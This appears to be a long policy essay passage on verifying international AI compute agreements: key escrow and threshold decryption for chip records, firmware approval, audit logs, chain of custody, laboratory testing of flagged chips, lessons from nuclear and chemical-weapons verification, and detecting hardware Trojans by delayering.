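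The less an examination discloses, the more suspicious it is to refuse one, because innocent owners with other secrets to protect have less reason to refuse. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 100 of 1,000 flagged owners are guilty, and that 90% of the guilty owners and 20% of the innocent ones refuse. That makes 90 guilty refusals and 180 innocent ones, so a third of those who refuse are guilty. Now suppose that the panel opens records only inside a secure evaluation environment, and that only 5% of innocent owners still refuse. There are then 90 guilty refusals and 45 innocent ones, so two thirds of those who refuse are guilty.

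Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as itself a procedural violation. This seems well suited to a single flagged chip, because nobody has to claim that the owner ran a forbidden job, and the penalty can be proportionate to the refusal.

Baker and colleagues also list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, which the verifying party could use after a veto. It could first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. Next it could check the suspicious facility more intensively, for example by sampling more chips and interviewing more staff. It could then ask for more people to inspect the owner's declarations, starting with the owner's employees. In extreme cases it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its data centres during the investigation.

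An innocent owner with a military secret might accept extra checks on its other chips in exchange for keeping one record closed. But a state that values its secret training run more than it fears the penalty will also accept the penalty to keep its record closed.

Another remedy is to require agreement from each bloc and from neutral states. One way to do this is to split the key into three parts, all of which are necessary. Each of the two rival blocs gets one part, and either of two members can use it on the bloc's behalf. The third part goes to three neutral states under a 2-of-3 rule. Opening a record then takes four of the seven holders, in the right combination. If each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, the panel can act in

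0.99 × 0.99 × 0.972 ≈ 95%

of cases. Secret reading requires an accomplice in both blocs as well as two neutrals. The owner cannot block a request alone, because its ally could supply the bloc's part. Whether the ally would ever dare to is another matter. If not, the owner still has a veto in practice.

*Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, by Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues, describes a related design for police access to encrypted data. A committee can decrypt only part of the secret that unlocks a user's data, and the service's operator keeps the other part offline. Even a committee with a corrupt majority therefore cannot read anything alone. For chip records, whoever stores the encrypted records could hold the operator's part.

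The parties could set different decryption rules for different data. The chip could encrypt power readings and tamper logs so that any three of five panel members can decrypt them, with no veto for the owner. Decrypting snapshots of the weights could also require the owner's key share. This would probably settle many cases, including the opening one, without a dispute over the veto.

### Keys for reading, signing and updating

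A chip under an agreement depends on three sets of keys, which do different jobs.

| Keys | Purpose | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption keys | Open escrowed records | Read past records |
| Attestation keys: each chip's device key, and the key that certifies it | Show that a statement comes from a genuine chip | Pass off a fake chip or a false record as genuine |
| Firmware approval keys | Authorise new firmware | Change what chips record, or disable them |

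Theft of a decryption key is harder to notice than theft of a signing key. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer point out in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* that someone can misuse a stolen decryption key without leaving any detectable trace. A thief who uses a signing key produces forged certificates or malicious programs, which someone may eventually find.

Different groups should control the firmware, decryption and attestation keys, because a body that held two of these sets could do more damage than with either alone. With the firmware and decryption keys, it could make chips record more than the agreement allows and then read the results. With the firmware and attestation keys, it could make a chip report false information and then certify that chip as trustworthy. A body with all three sets could read an owner's real records, invent a plausible incriminating one and sign it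 as if it came from the owner's chip, and checking signatures would not expose the forgery. For the same reason, no alliance should have enough members to reach the threshold in more than one group.

The flexHEG proposal deals mainly with firmware. On consumer devices, the maker typically signs updates with its own key. Petrie and Aarne want AI chips to accept an update only if *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might take a smaller majority. An update could also change who approves later ones, so a group that can meet the threshold today could keep control permanently.

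Aarne and Petrie start from a stricter rule, under which every major state or bloc has to sign each firmware version. Each version expires after perhaps three months, and a chip without a newer one locks down or falls back to a restricted set of rules. This forces owners to stay up to date, but it would also let one approver coerce the others by refusing to sign. The most dangerous case would be a state that bypassed the controls on its own chips and then let everyone else's shut down. Aarne and Petrie would therefore add a safeguard, such as letting a majority extend the life of the current version.

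Requiring unanimity seems more reasonable for firmware updates than for opening records. If the approvers can't agree on an update, a majority can keep the old rules in force while they argue, but a disagreement among key holders over opening a record may end the investigation.

A few approvers could secretly extend an old version after everyone has agreed on a stricter one, and keep using it in some of their data centres. Petrie and Aarne note that proving someone signed an update is trivial, but proving that they didn't would probably take evidence from every device containing the signing key. They suggest keeping each approver's key in a hardened processor that puts a serial number on everything it signs. A missing number would then reveal a secret signature, although the details still need research.

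### How other institutions control their keys

The best-known shared key protects the internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the root signing key in hardened devices at two sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community in various countries, and at least three of them must take part before ICANN's staff can use the key. A separate group of seven holds the means of recovering the key from a backup, and five of them must take part in a recovery. By the rule above, five volunteers could block ordinary use, but only three would be needed to block recovery.

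ICANN normally holds these ceremonies four times a year, follows a published script and streams them online. The volunteers' absences are not always independent. In April 2020 the pandemic kept most of them at home at once, so several sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff and watched remotely. The low threshold also suits a signing key better than a decryption key, because outsiders can check what ICANN has signed.

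The organisation set up to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses keys to sign data from its monitoring stations, so that users can detect changes. The treaty gives all its members access to the data, so no joint panel is needed to decrypt it. The closest equivalent to opening a chip's record is an on-site inspection, which needs at least 30 votes on a 51-member executive council. It would therefore take 22 members to block one, and the inspected state has no veto. But the treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tested how governments would vote.

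The International Atomic Energy Agency works more like a single trusted secretariat. Its modern surveillance cameras sign and encrypt their pictures, and its inspectors can decrypt them without asking a panel of states. Governments accept this for pictures of fuel ponds and reactor halls, but they would probably be much less willing to let one agency read a leading model's weights.

### A public log of every opening

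The owner needs a way to find out if the panel opens a record improperly. A public log could show when the panel opened a record, without revealing the contents.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) proposes such a log for American court orders that require technology companies to hand over user data. Courts often keep these orders secret so that suspects don't find out, but secrecy also makes abuse easier. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 had forged judges' signatures to keep an eavesdropping scheme going for about a year.

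In this design, a judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a log that nobody can edit, along with the date the order stops being secret. The police post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The public can check that the steps are consistent without learning the suspect's name. When the secrecy period ends, the court opens its commitment, and everyone can confirm that it has not changed the order.

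For a flagged chip, the log could work like this:

1. The verifying party posts a commitment to its request, which names the chip, the hours and the grounds.
2. It gives the owner and the key holders the request and the random number behind the commitment, so that they can check the entry.
3. Each holder that agrees posts a commitment to its approval, with a proof that it concerns this request.
4. The store posts an entry when it releases the encrypted record.
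5. After an agreed delay, the parties open the commitments, unless the location of the chip is itself secret.

An outsider would see only that the panel opened a record on a certain day. Even that could reveal too much if the panel covers a state with one military data centre. Frankle and colleagues had a similar concern about courts in areas with little crime, where a new entry could alert a criminal organisation. Their system can also publish totals without revealing the individual numbers. Each judge splits a count into twelve random-looking shares, one for each regional appeals court, and the twelve courts jointly compute the sum. Panels for different states could use the same method to publish how many records they have opened in total.

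But people who intend to break the rules can post nothing to the log. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that the police and a company could collude to do this. Similarly, *k* dishonest key holders could decrypt a stolen copy of a record without telling anyone.

Kaptchuk's *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* argues that a master key should be mathematically impossible to use until the audit trail exists. Green and colleagues found a way to do this for future messages. The police first publish a notice of their warrant, and users' devices then encrypt messages so that the police can read only those the warrant covers. A similar method could cover the work a chip does after it is flagged.

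It would not help with records from the two nights before the flag, because the chip encrypted them before anyone requested them. For past records, Green and colleagues would need encryption that uses proof of publication as the key. Cryptographers doubt that a general version exists. Green and colleagues also prove that any system meeting their definition for past records would provide such encryption for a related set of statements. They conclude that access to past records may be inherently open to abuse, and don't propose their designs for practical use.

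Fetzer and colleagues avoid the problem by trusting a committee. Its members check that a valid warrant is on the log before they decrypt anything, and they stay anonymous until they have acted, which makes them hard to bribe. A corrupt majority could skip the check, but it would still lack the operator's part of the secret. The researchers' sample application, a messaging system, is not yet practical because its encrypted messages are too large. Governments might also refuse to entrust military records to anonymous key holders.

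Hardware could enforce some limits that the mathematics can't. The hardened processor that numbers an approver's signatures could also hold a decryption share, use it only when given proof of a log entry, and count every use. Inspectors could compare the counter with the log. However, each holder would keep its processor on its own premises for years and have plenty of time to attack it.

Keeping the encrypted records in a jointly sealed room on the owner's site may offer better protection. Dishonest key holders would still have to get a copy out of the building, and the owner would have a good chance of noticing.

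## What can a neutral laboratory test without learning what the chip computed?

Escrowed records help only if a device made them at the time, but the chip itself is evidence even without records. A laboratory can examine most of the chip without seeing any weights or data, because the memory that held them loses its contents when the power is off. The chip still holds evidence of its identity, firmware and physical condition. The owner has to trust the laboratory to test nothing else, and the verifying party has to trust that the chip in the laboratory is the one that monitoring flagged.

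### From the rack to the laboratory

The owner's technician should probably remove the chip while inspectors from the verifying party watch and film, because an inspector working inside a server could plant a device. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it exceedingly unlikely that inspectors using only their senses would pick up highly sensitive information in a data centre. They would mainly see the layout, the equipment and the cables.

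It is harder to decide when to cut the power. The agreement could require the owner to disconnect the flagged chip's server from the network and leave it running until the inspectors arrive. Otherwise the owner could clear the memory and blame a power failure. The removal might then go like this:

1. The chip signs a random number from the inspectors and the latest entry in its tamper log.
2. The owner reads out the chip's counters in front of the inspectors.
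3. The owner copies the high-bandwidth memory, encrypts the copy to the joint panel and gives the inspectors its hash.
4. The technician cuts the power, and everyone waits for the memory to empty.
5. The technician takes out the board, and both sides seal it in a box.

Without the third step, clearing the memory would protect the weights but destroy the evidence. In the opening case, the loss might be small, because the chip has probably run other jobs since the two suspicious nights and its memory is now full of secrets unrelated to the flag. But clearing the memory would also erase any hostile code in it. The encrypted copy might preserve that code, although altered firmware could falsify the copy. The examiners can't easily bypass the firmware, because the memory stacks connect to the compute die inside the package.

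It is fairly easy to prove that the high-bandwidth memory is empty. This memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away unless the chip keeps refreshing it. In 2008, Alex Halderman and colleagues recovered encryption keys from ordinary computer memory seconds to minutes after a power cut, and much later if they cooled the memory. Both sides could therefore make sure the memory is empty, without trusting any software, by watching the unpowered board for a few hours at room temperature.

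For memory that keeps its contents without power, the parties can use the same random-data test that checks a running machine for hidden jobs. If the memory holds *M* bits and the owner kept *s* bits of old data there, only *M* − *s* of the random bits would fit, and the owner would have a 1 in 2ˢ chance of guessing the rest. The test does not work if the memory is larger than its label states, or if the random bits can be stored elsewhere. Many flash drives have spare blocks that ordinary commands cannot reach, so it is simpler to leave the server's disks behind.

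| Part | What it could give away | Treatment before transport | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Weights, data | Encrypted copy, then hours without power | Code that existed only in memory, if the copy is false |
| Counters | How busy the chip was | Read out while the power is on | Anything nobody read |
| Firmware storage | Firmware version, list of faults | Copied and hashed, then left intact | None |
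| Fuses and device key | The chip's identity | Left intact | None, unless opening the enclosure erases the key |
| Server disks | Weights, data, customers' names | Kept at the data centre | None, but the laboratory cannot tell whom the chip worked for |

Each side fears that the other will swap or alter the chip during transport, so both put seals on the box, send a courier and sign a record at every handover, with the time and photographs of the seals. Harack and colleagues mention a simple way to identify a chip, which is to glue glitter to it. Inspectors can photograph the glitter pattern at the rack and compare it on arrival. If the chip has a tamper-responding enclosure, the box also needs a battery.

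### Tests that leave the chip working

An identity challenge takes less than a second. The laboratory sends the chip a random number to sign, then checks the signature against the public key that the parties registered at installation. A shielded room prevents the chip from passing the challenge to another machine by radio. The test reveals nothing about workloads, but another chip with a stolen copy of the key would also pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the same weakness in using chips' signatures to verify their location. If the owner's story in the opening case is true, the signature will not match the declared chip's key but will match the key of another genuine chip, which should appear in the owner's list of spares.

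To check the firmware, the laboratory should read the flash memory directly with its own equipment, because altered firmware could return false data. It hashes the code, leaving out areas that differ from chip to chip, such as the serial number, and compares the result with the hashes of the maker's official releases. In the opening case, an official version that the owner forgot to declare would fit the story about an update, but a version that the maker never issued would not. The laboratory also learns which known weaknesses the owner has not fixed. A mismatch doesn't show what the altered code does. Someone would have to read the code to find out, preferably with the maker's help.

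X-rays can show solder joints, the wiring inside the package and any extra component on the board. Silicon lets near-infrared light through, so a camera can photograph the circuits from the back of the die. Both methods can reveal crude changes, such as an added chip, a rerouted wire or a different die under the same label. But ordinary laboratory machines resolve details of roughly a micrometre, and the transistors are many times smaller. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without damaging it. The images show how the maker arranged the package, but nothing about workloads. Strong X-rays can corrupt flash memory, so the laboratory should copy the firmware first.

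Electrical tests compare the suspect chip with a reference chip that both sides accept as genuine. The laboratory runs the same harmless program on both and measures their current, temperature, radio emissions and the time each step takes. Large differences could reveal disabled circuits, a changed clock or hidden firmware activity. But genuine chips also differ, often by several percent, because of manufacturing variation. A hidden circuit of 10,000 transistors would be one part in eight million of an H100, so its effect on the total current would be far too small to notice. Measurements taken close to the circuit, or of the exact signal path it disturbs, would be more likely to detect it.

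Transistors also slow down slightly with use, and researchers have measured this slowdown to detect old chips sold as new. The same measurement might distinguish an unused spare from a chip that had trained models for a year, but probably not one hour of use from two nights.

The electrical tests pose a risk to the owner because the power a device draws while it uses a secret key can reveal the key, as Paul Kocher and colleagues showed in 1999. If the laboratory measured the current during many identity challenges, it might extract the device key and could then forge the chip's signatures. The parties should therefore disconnect the probes before each challenge and limit the number of signatures.

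### Where does a genuine chip come from?

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that every comparison with a reference object depends on that object being authentic. Neither the chip's owner nor the verifying party will accept a reference chip from the other, because the owner may have altered it in the same way as the suspect chip, and the verifying party may have altered it to make the suspect chip fail the comparison.

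*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) proposes that a joint team visit a missile base unannounced and pick a warhead at random as the reference. This warhead is likely to be genuine because a state is unlikely to keep dummies on its working missiles. Inspectors could also pick reference chips from a busy data centre without warning, but this would be weaker evidence that the chips are genuine, because a chip with secret extra functions can still do its ordinary work.

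Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) describes the alternative of measuring a large set of warheads, including some that the inspector selected from deployed missiles. If all of them match and at least some are real, they are all real. For chips, the parties could draw the set from several countries' data centres, so that no single owner could have altered them all. Comparing the chips would not reveal a weakness that the maker had built into every one. Harack and colleagues also point out that there is no known way to prove two leading-edge chips identical, so a match would not be conclusive.

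The parties also need several reference chips to find out how much genuine chips vary. Suppose the laboratory compares the suspect chip with 20 reference chips. If all 21 are genuine, the suspect has a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, of drawing the most current. Over 50 different measurements, it will be either the highest or the lowest in nearly five on average (50 × 2/21), so a laboratory that looks for anything unusual will probably find something even if the chip is genuine. The parties should therefore agree on the measurements and the limits before anyone tests the chip.

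### Information barriers

These tests can still expose the maker's secrets, and a dishonest laboratory could record more than it reports. An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. Information barriers were developed so that inspectors could confirm that a nuclear warhead is real without learning its secret design.

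The barrier has to satisfy both the warhead's owner and the inspectors, who don't trust each other. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston use "certification" for assuring the owner that the equipment leaks nothing, and "authentication" for assuring the inspectors that the light reflects a real measurement. The owner will probably keep the equipment before each inspection and could tamper with it. If the inspectors kept it instead, the owner would worry that they had hidden a recorder in it.

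The barrier can check agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the object with a reference. Glaser and colleagues warn that property checks are easier to cheat, because the owner knows exactly which changes will stay within the limits. A barrier for chips could check whether the firmware is on an approved list, or whether the chip's electrical behaviour falls within the range of the reference chips.

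### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid collecting the secret. Their 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If these buckets held 612 marbles each and the bags held 37 each, Bob counts 649 in both buckets. He knows that the bags match, but not how many of the 649 marbles came from each bag.

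*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applied zero-knowledge proofs to neutron measurements. Inspectors want to know whether a warhead offered for dismantlement matches a reference warhead. A neutron beam passes through each object to a row of detectors, and the number of neutrons reaching each detector depends on the shape and material in the way. Together, the counts would form a picture of the design.

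To hide the picture, the owner secretly preloads the detectors with its negative. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 400 counts through at one position and 900 at another, and the parties have agreed on a total of 1,200 at each position. The owner preloads 800 and 300. After the exposure, both detectors read about 1,200, apart from random noise of about 35 (√1,200). The inspectors could have predicted these readings, so they learn only that the object matches the preload. If a fake lets 500 counts through at the first position, the detector there reads about 1,300.

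The owner could preload a negative of the fake instead. The inspectors therefore decide at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference and which goes behind the inspected object. If the owner prepared one false set, it has a 50% chance of ending up behind the fake. According to Glaser and Goldston (2015), the inspectors have 50% confidence after one round and 95% after five. This is close to the 1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97% expected if the owner's chance of escaping detection halves with each round. Cheating also puts the owner's secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves part of the picture in the readings.

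Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on blocks of steel and aluminium. Their detectors were tubes of gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to hack. The matching object gave a flat pattern, as predicted. They then swapped the blocks from left to right, added a steel block or removed one, and each change showed up clearly. Replacing one steel block with aluminium was harder to detect. That result had a 1.3% probability of arising by chance, and they thought it called for a stricter test or more repetitions. They used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one neutron energy.

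Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds when the owner presents several objects at once. Suppose there is one genuine reference and nine fakes, and the owner supplies nine false preloads and one true one. The inspectors will put the true preload behind the reference with probability 1/10, and then every object passes. In the other cases, suppose the test misses the mismatch at most 10% of the time. The owner then escapes with probability

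0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Further rounds would reduce this.

Some of the method could carry over to chips. X-ray counts add up like neutron counts, so a preloaded detector could plausibly compare the packages of two chips without showing the maker's layout. Nobody appears to have tried this. Detectors without software and random assignment by the inspectors are useful in any comparison. For firmware, which is already digital, commitments and ordinary zero-knowledge proofs would be much simpler.

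But the changes that matter most in a chip may be far too small for such a detector to resolve. Normal variation between chips would also leave a pattern in the readings instead of pure noise, so a match would reveal a little information about the chip. More importantly, inspectors would learn less from a match between chips than from one between warheads. A match shows that a warhead is genuine, which is what the inspectors need to know, but a chip identical to the reference could still have run a forbidden training job.

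### Electronics that both sides trust

Arms-control projects have had limited success with information barriers. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on one in the Trilateral Initiative. Glaser and colleagues note that the barrier was meant to confirm only that plutonium was present, that its mass met a minimum, and that its isotopes were within limits. Philippe and colleagues wrote in 2016 that trusted barriers had so far proved difficult to implement.

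One response is to use very simple electronics. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an experimental barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with a few thousand transistors. The processor's makers could not have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and examiners can check the whole circuit under a microscope. An H100 has roughly 20 million times as many transistors.

Treaties in force have required much less of their equipment. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty signed in 2010, inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. They checked the counters against a known neutron source but hardly tested the software for tampering. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* found that even decades of research had not produced a fully worked-out protocol.

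A chip laboratory has an advantage over these projects because the high-bandwidth memory is empty by the time the chip arrives. Faulty instruments might expose the maker's design or the device key, but not the owner's weights. Each side could therefore bring its own instruments and repeat the other's tests.

### How neutral laboratories work in practice

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relies on laboratories in its member states. To qualify, a laboratory needs accreditation and must score at least two As and a B in three consecutive proficiency tests. Samples that leave the inspected site go to at least two of these laboratories, and the inspected state may keep a portion for its own tests. The OPCW hides the samples' origin and adds control samples whose contents it knows, to catch mistakes.

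Even this system did not prevent a political dispute over the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, but the OPCW did not say in its report who had made it. Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that a BZ precursor was in a control sample that it had prepared itself.

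Laboratories can't divide a chip between them as they can a chemical sample, but a second laboratory can repeat any test that leaves the chip unchanged, which is a good reason to prefer such tests. The proficiency tests would carry over to chips particularly well. Someone could secretly alter some chips, mix them with untouched ones and see which the laboratories detect. This would provide error rates, which both sides need to judge how reliable a result is.

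The IAEA has its own laboratories near Vienna and a network of others that member states nominate and the agency tests. It codes samples to conceal their origin. In 2003 the network found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from Iran, which blamed contaminated equipment bought abroad. The agency could check this only after Pakistan supplied centrifuge parts for comparison, and in 2005 it concluded that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles. The investigation took about two years because the laboratories needed a reference that one state controlled. A chip laboratory would similarly depend on the chip's maker for a reference.

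Harack and colleagues report that Huawei and Microsoft have let governments examine source code under tight physical control. Huawei's British evaluation centre in Banbury, which opened in 2010, is the closest precedent for examining a rival's electronics. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, but the staff needed British security clearance, and the intelligence agency GCHQ took the lead in choosing its senior managers. From 2014 a board chaired by a British official supervised the work, and outside auditors checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei.

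This mixed arrangement produced frank reports. In 2018 the board said it could offer only limited assurance about national security risks, and in 2019 it reported serious engineering flaws. The centre could read Huawei's source code but had great difficulty showing that the programs running on British networks came from that code. British officials did not attribute the flaws to interference by the Chinese state. In 2020 the government nevertheless ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks, because new American sanctions would force the company to change suppliers and make its products harder to assess. The centre lost much of its usefulness because of those sanctions.

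### Who could examine a leading chip?

The best examiners are the firms that design and make the chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and TSMC in Taiwan. Harack and colleagues expect these firms and their governments to resist any inspection that could reveal trade secrets. An outside laboratory without the design files would struggle to tell an odd but intended circuit from a malicious one. Even with the files, the laboratory would have to check whether the scanned chip layout matches them, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

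Other candidates include universities, national laboratories and commercial firms that analyse competitors' chips. Imec, a research institute in Belgium, has much of the necessary expertise, but it works closely with the leading chip companies, and Belgium is in NATO. China might well prefer a laboratory in Singapore or Switzerland, perhaps with staff from several countries. A country could build neutral expertise over time, but its specialists would need other regular work, since a few flagged chips a year would not keep them in practice.

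Pay would be another obstacle to staffing a laboratory. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put inspectors' salaries at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. They also blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment for a loss of expertise. Chip specialists may earn less than AI engineers, but the laboratory would still have to compete with industry for them. It might have to borrow staff from chip makers and accept the conflict of interest.

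### A laboratory abroad or a room at the data centre

The alternative is a room at the owner's data centre that both sides equip and guard. It is large enough for identity challenges, firmware comparison, electrical tests and a small X-ray machine.

| | Neutral laboratory | Joint room at the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Days of travel, with several handovers | A short walk under cameras |
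| Instruments | The best available | Whatever both sides can install and check |
| Owner's main fear | Others copy the chip's design or key | Inspectors learn about the site |
| Verifying party's main fear | Someone swaps the chip on the way | The owner interferes with the room |
| If the agreement collapses | The host country or the other side may keep the chip | The owner keeps the chip and the instruments |

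Harack and colleagues discuss the same choice for a neutral data centre that would check secret models. They favour a country that is not closely aligned with either side, and joint control of everything that enters or leaves. Each party might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers in an emergency. They acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. A laboratory that accepts only chips with empty memory has less to protect, so it should be easier to build.

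Human assessors can't forget a secret they have seen, whereas a computer's memory can be wiped by both sides. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could report a single bit for each judgement and accept a ban on working for any state or major AI firm for some years. The ban seems excessive for someone comparing firmware hashes, but it might suit an examiner who has to read the owner's undeclared code.

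Precedent favours the joint room for an agreement between two states. In Andersson Sundén and colleagues' data, the parties inspect each other in 95% of the compliance mechanisms in bilateral treaties, while 47.4% of those in multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors. For a multilateral AI treaty, they recommend a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. The United States and China would probably start with their own inspectors in a shared room and need a neutral laboratory mainly when they disagree about the results, or when tests require instruments too large or specialised to install at every data centre.

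## What does taking a chip apart reveal, and what does it miss?

Tests that leave a chip working can't show its individual transistors. A laboratory can see them only by stripping the chip layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Chip companies already do this to find out why a product failed or whether a competitor copied a patented design. Nobody appears to have published a study that searched a whole leading accelerator for tampering.

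An owner can't add transistors to a finished chip, so an examiner has only a few kinds of tampering to look for. A technician with a focused ion beam can cut wires on the die or join them with new metal, which leaves marks. Someone could also hide an extra chip in the package or replace the die with one that a factory altered. A malicious change to the circuit, called a hardware Trojan, has to be made before manufacture, either in the design or in the masks used to print the chip.

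### From the package to the circuit diagram

The work goes roughly like this:

1. The examiners open the package and separate the compute die from the memory stacks.
2. They polish or etch away one layer of the die. The transistors are at the bottom, under many layers of metal wiring. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for a modern chip.
3. They scan the exposed surface with an electron microscope, which can show details of a few nanometres but covers only a tiny area at a time.
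4. Software joins the overlapping pictures into one image of the layer. CASA's *How idea stealers tick*, from a research cluster in Bochum, Germany, shows the bottom layer of one chip assembled from 2,000 pictures.
5. The examiners repeat this for the next layer, and software lines up the layers so that each wire meets the right connection below it.
6. They compare the result with the maker's design file or with images of a reference chip.

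A comparison with a reference chip doesn't require the design file, but it destroys two chips and misses any flaw that both share. A comparison with the design file shows only that the factory built what the file describes. Baker and colleagues point out that if nobody trusts the designer, someone also has to check that the file matches the circuit the engineers claim to have designed, and that this circuit contains no deliberate flaw. One way to check the file is to rerun the design software, but that can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

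Scanning every layer in turn could take too long for an agreement that needs timely answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that, at considerable expense, laboratories could take 100 identical chips, strip each one down to a different layer, and scan all the layers at once. They could also use microscopes with many beams, and average out noise by scanning extra copies of each layer. But this requires identical chips, and if the suspicion is that someone altered only the flagged chip, there is just one copy of each layer to scan.

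### A blind test on four chips

The best public evidence on how well such a search works comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Endres Puschner and colleagues published in 2023. *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a university announcement reprinted by Innovations Report, describes the experiment. The team had the design files and finished chips for four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (lower numbers mean newer generations with smaller transistors). They could not alter the finished chips, so one member made small changes to the design files. The others photographed the chips and compared the images with the altered files, without knowing what had been changed or where.

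To save work, they imaged only the lowest layers, from the back. These layers contain the standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each perform one small operation, such as inverting a signal. Designers build digital circuits from a library of typically a few hundred cell types.

The software compared more than 1.5 million cells one by one and found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised about 500 false alarms, or one for every 3,000 cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, the smallest of the four. Team member Steffen Becker told COMPAMED, a trade fair for medical technology suppliers, that the team had found every added cell on all four chips but missed three of the six cells on the smallest chip that had been replaced with a different type.

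Becker hoped that better microscopes or software would fix this. To find out, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their new method uses the positions of the vias, small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring and appear as bright dots. The researchers combined 50 examples of each cell type into a clean pattern. Their software then checked whether each cell on the chip fitted its supposed type better than any other. The table compares the two methods on the 24 replaced cells, six on each chip.

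| Generation | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed by the via method | False alarms from the via method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 6 | 0 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The new method found every replacement, although it did badly on the 65-nanometre images, often misidentifying other bright spots as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together because they fail for different reasons.

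### Cells that look the same

A real attacker would be harder to catch. Puschner's team chose the replacement cells at random, while someone hiding a Trojan would pick a cell that looks like the original.

Dorschel and colleagues found such lookalikes in all four libraries. Most are pairs of cells with opposite functions. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they are the same. In the 90-nanometre library, one version of the XOR cell has its vias in exactly the same places as one version of the XNOR cell. The 40-nanometre library also had one pair with identical vias, the 28-nanometre library had five, and the 65-nanometre library had only near matches. Sharper images of the via layer would help little with the identical pairs, and for some of them even the lowest layer of wiring would look almost the same.

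To show what an attacker could do with this, the researchers modified the design of Ibex, a small processor core. Replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any of them could read the processor's secret keys. The researchers tested this in simulation and did not manufacture the chips. A similar change to an accelerator's security circuits might let altered firmware pass as an approved version.

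Designers can remedy this before manufacture by avoiding the lookalike cells. Excluding the nine cell types in the identical 28-nanometre pairs increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. An agreement could require this of future accelerators, but that would not help with chips already in data centres.

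### How far this is from an H100

The 28-nanometre generation went on sale in about 2011. The H100 is made on a 4-nanometre-class process, roughly four generations later, and its transistors have a different, three-dimensional shape. Dorschel and colleagues expect smaller cells to be even harder to tell apart. On their scale, where 1 means identical via patterns, the average similarity between different cells was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. But they had only one library from each generation, so this is weak evidence for a trend.

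Size is another obstacle. The inspected area of one of the Bochum chips was about 2 square millimetres, while an H100 die measures about 814. A laboratory would need some 400 times as many pictures at the same magnification, and more in practice because smaller features need higher magnification. If an accelerator has five billion cells and the comparison still produces one false alarm per 3,000 cells, there would be about 1.7 million false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would take one person about 14 years of full-time work.

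Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the parts that matter most, such as the block of circuits that holds the keys and checks the firmware. This currently seems to be the only realistic option for a leading chip. But the examiners would need to confirm that the rest of the chip uses this block, because a dishonest maker could include a flawless one as a decoy.

### Changes that leave the layout intact

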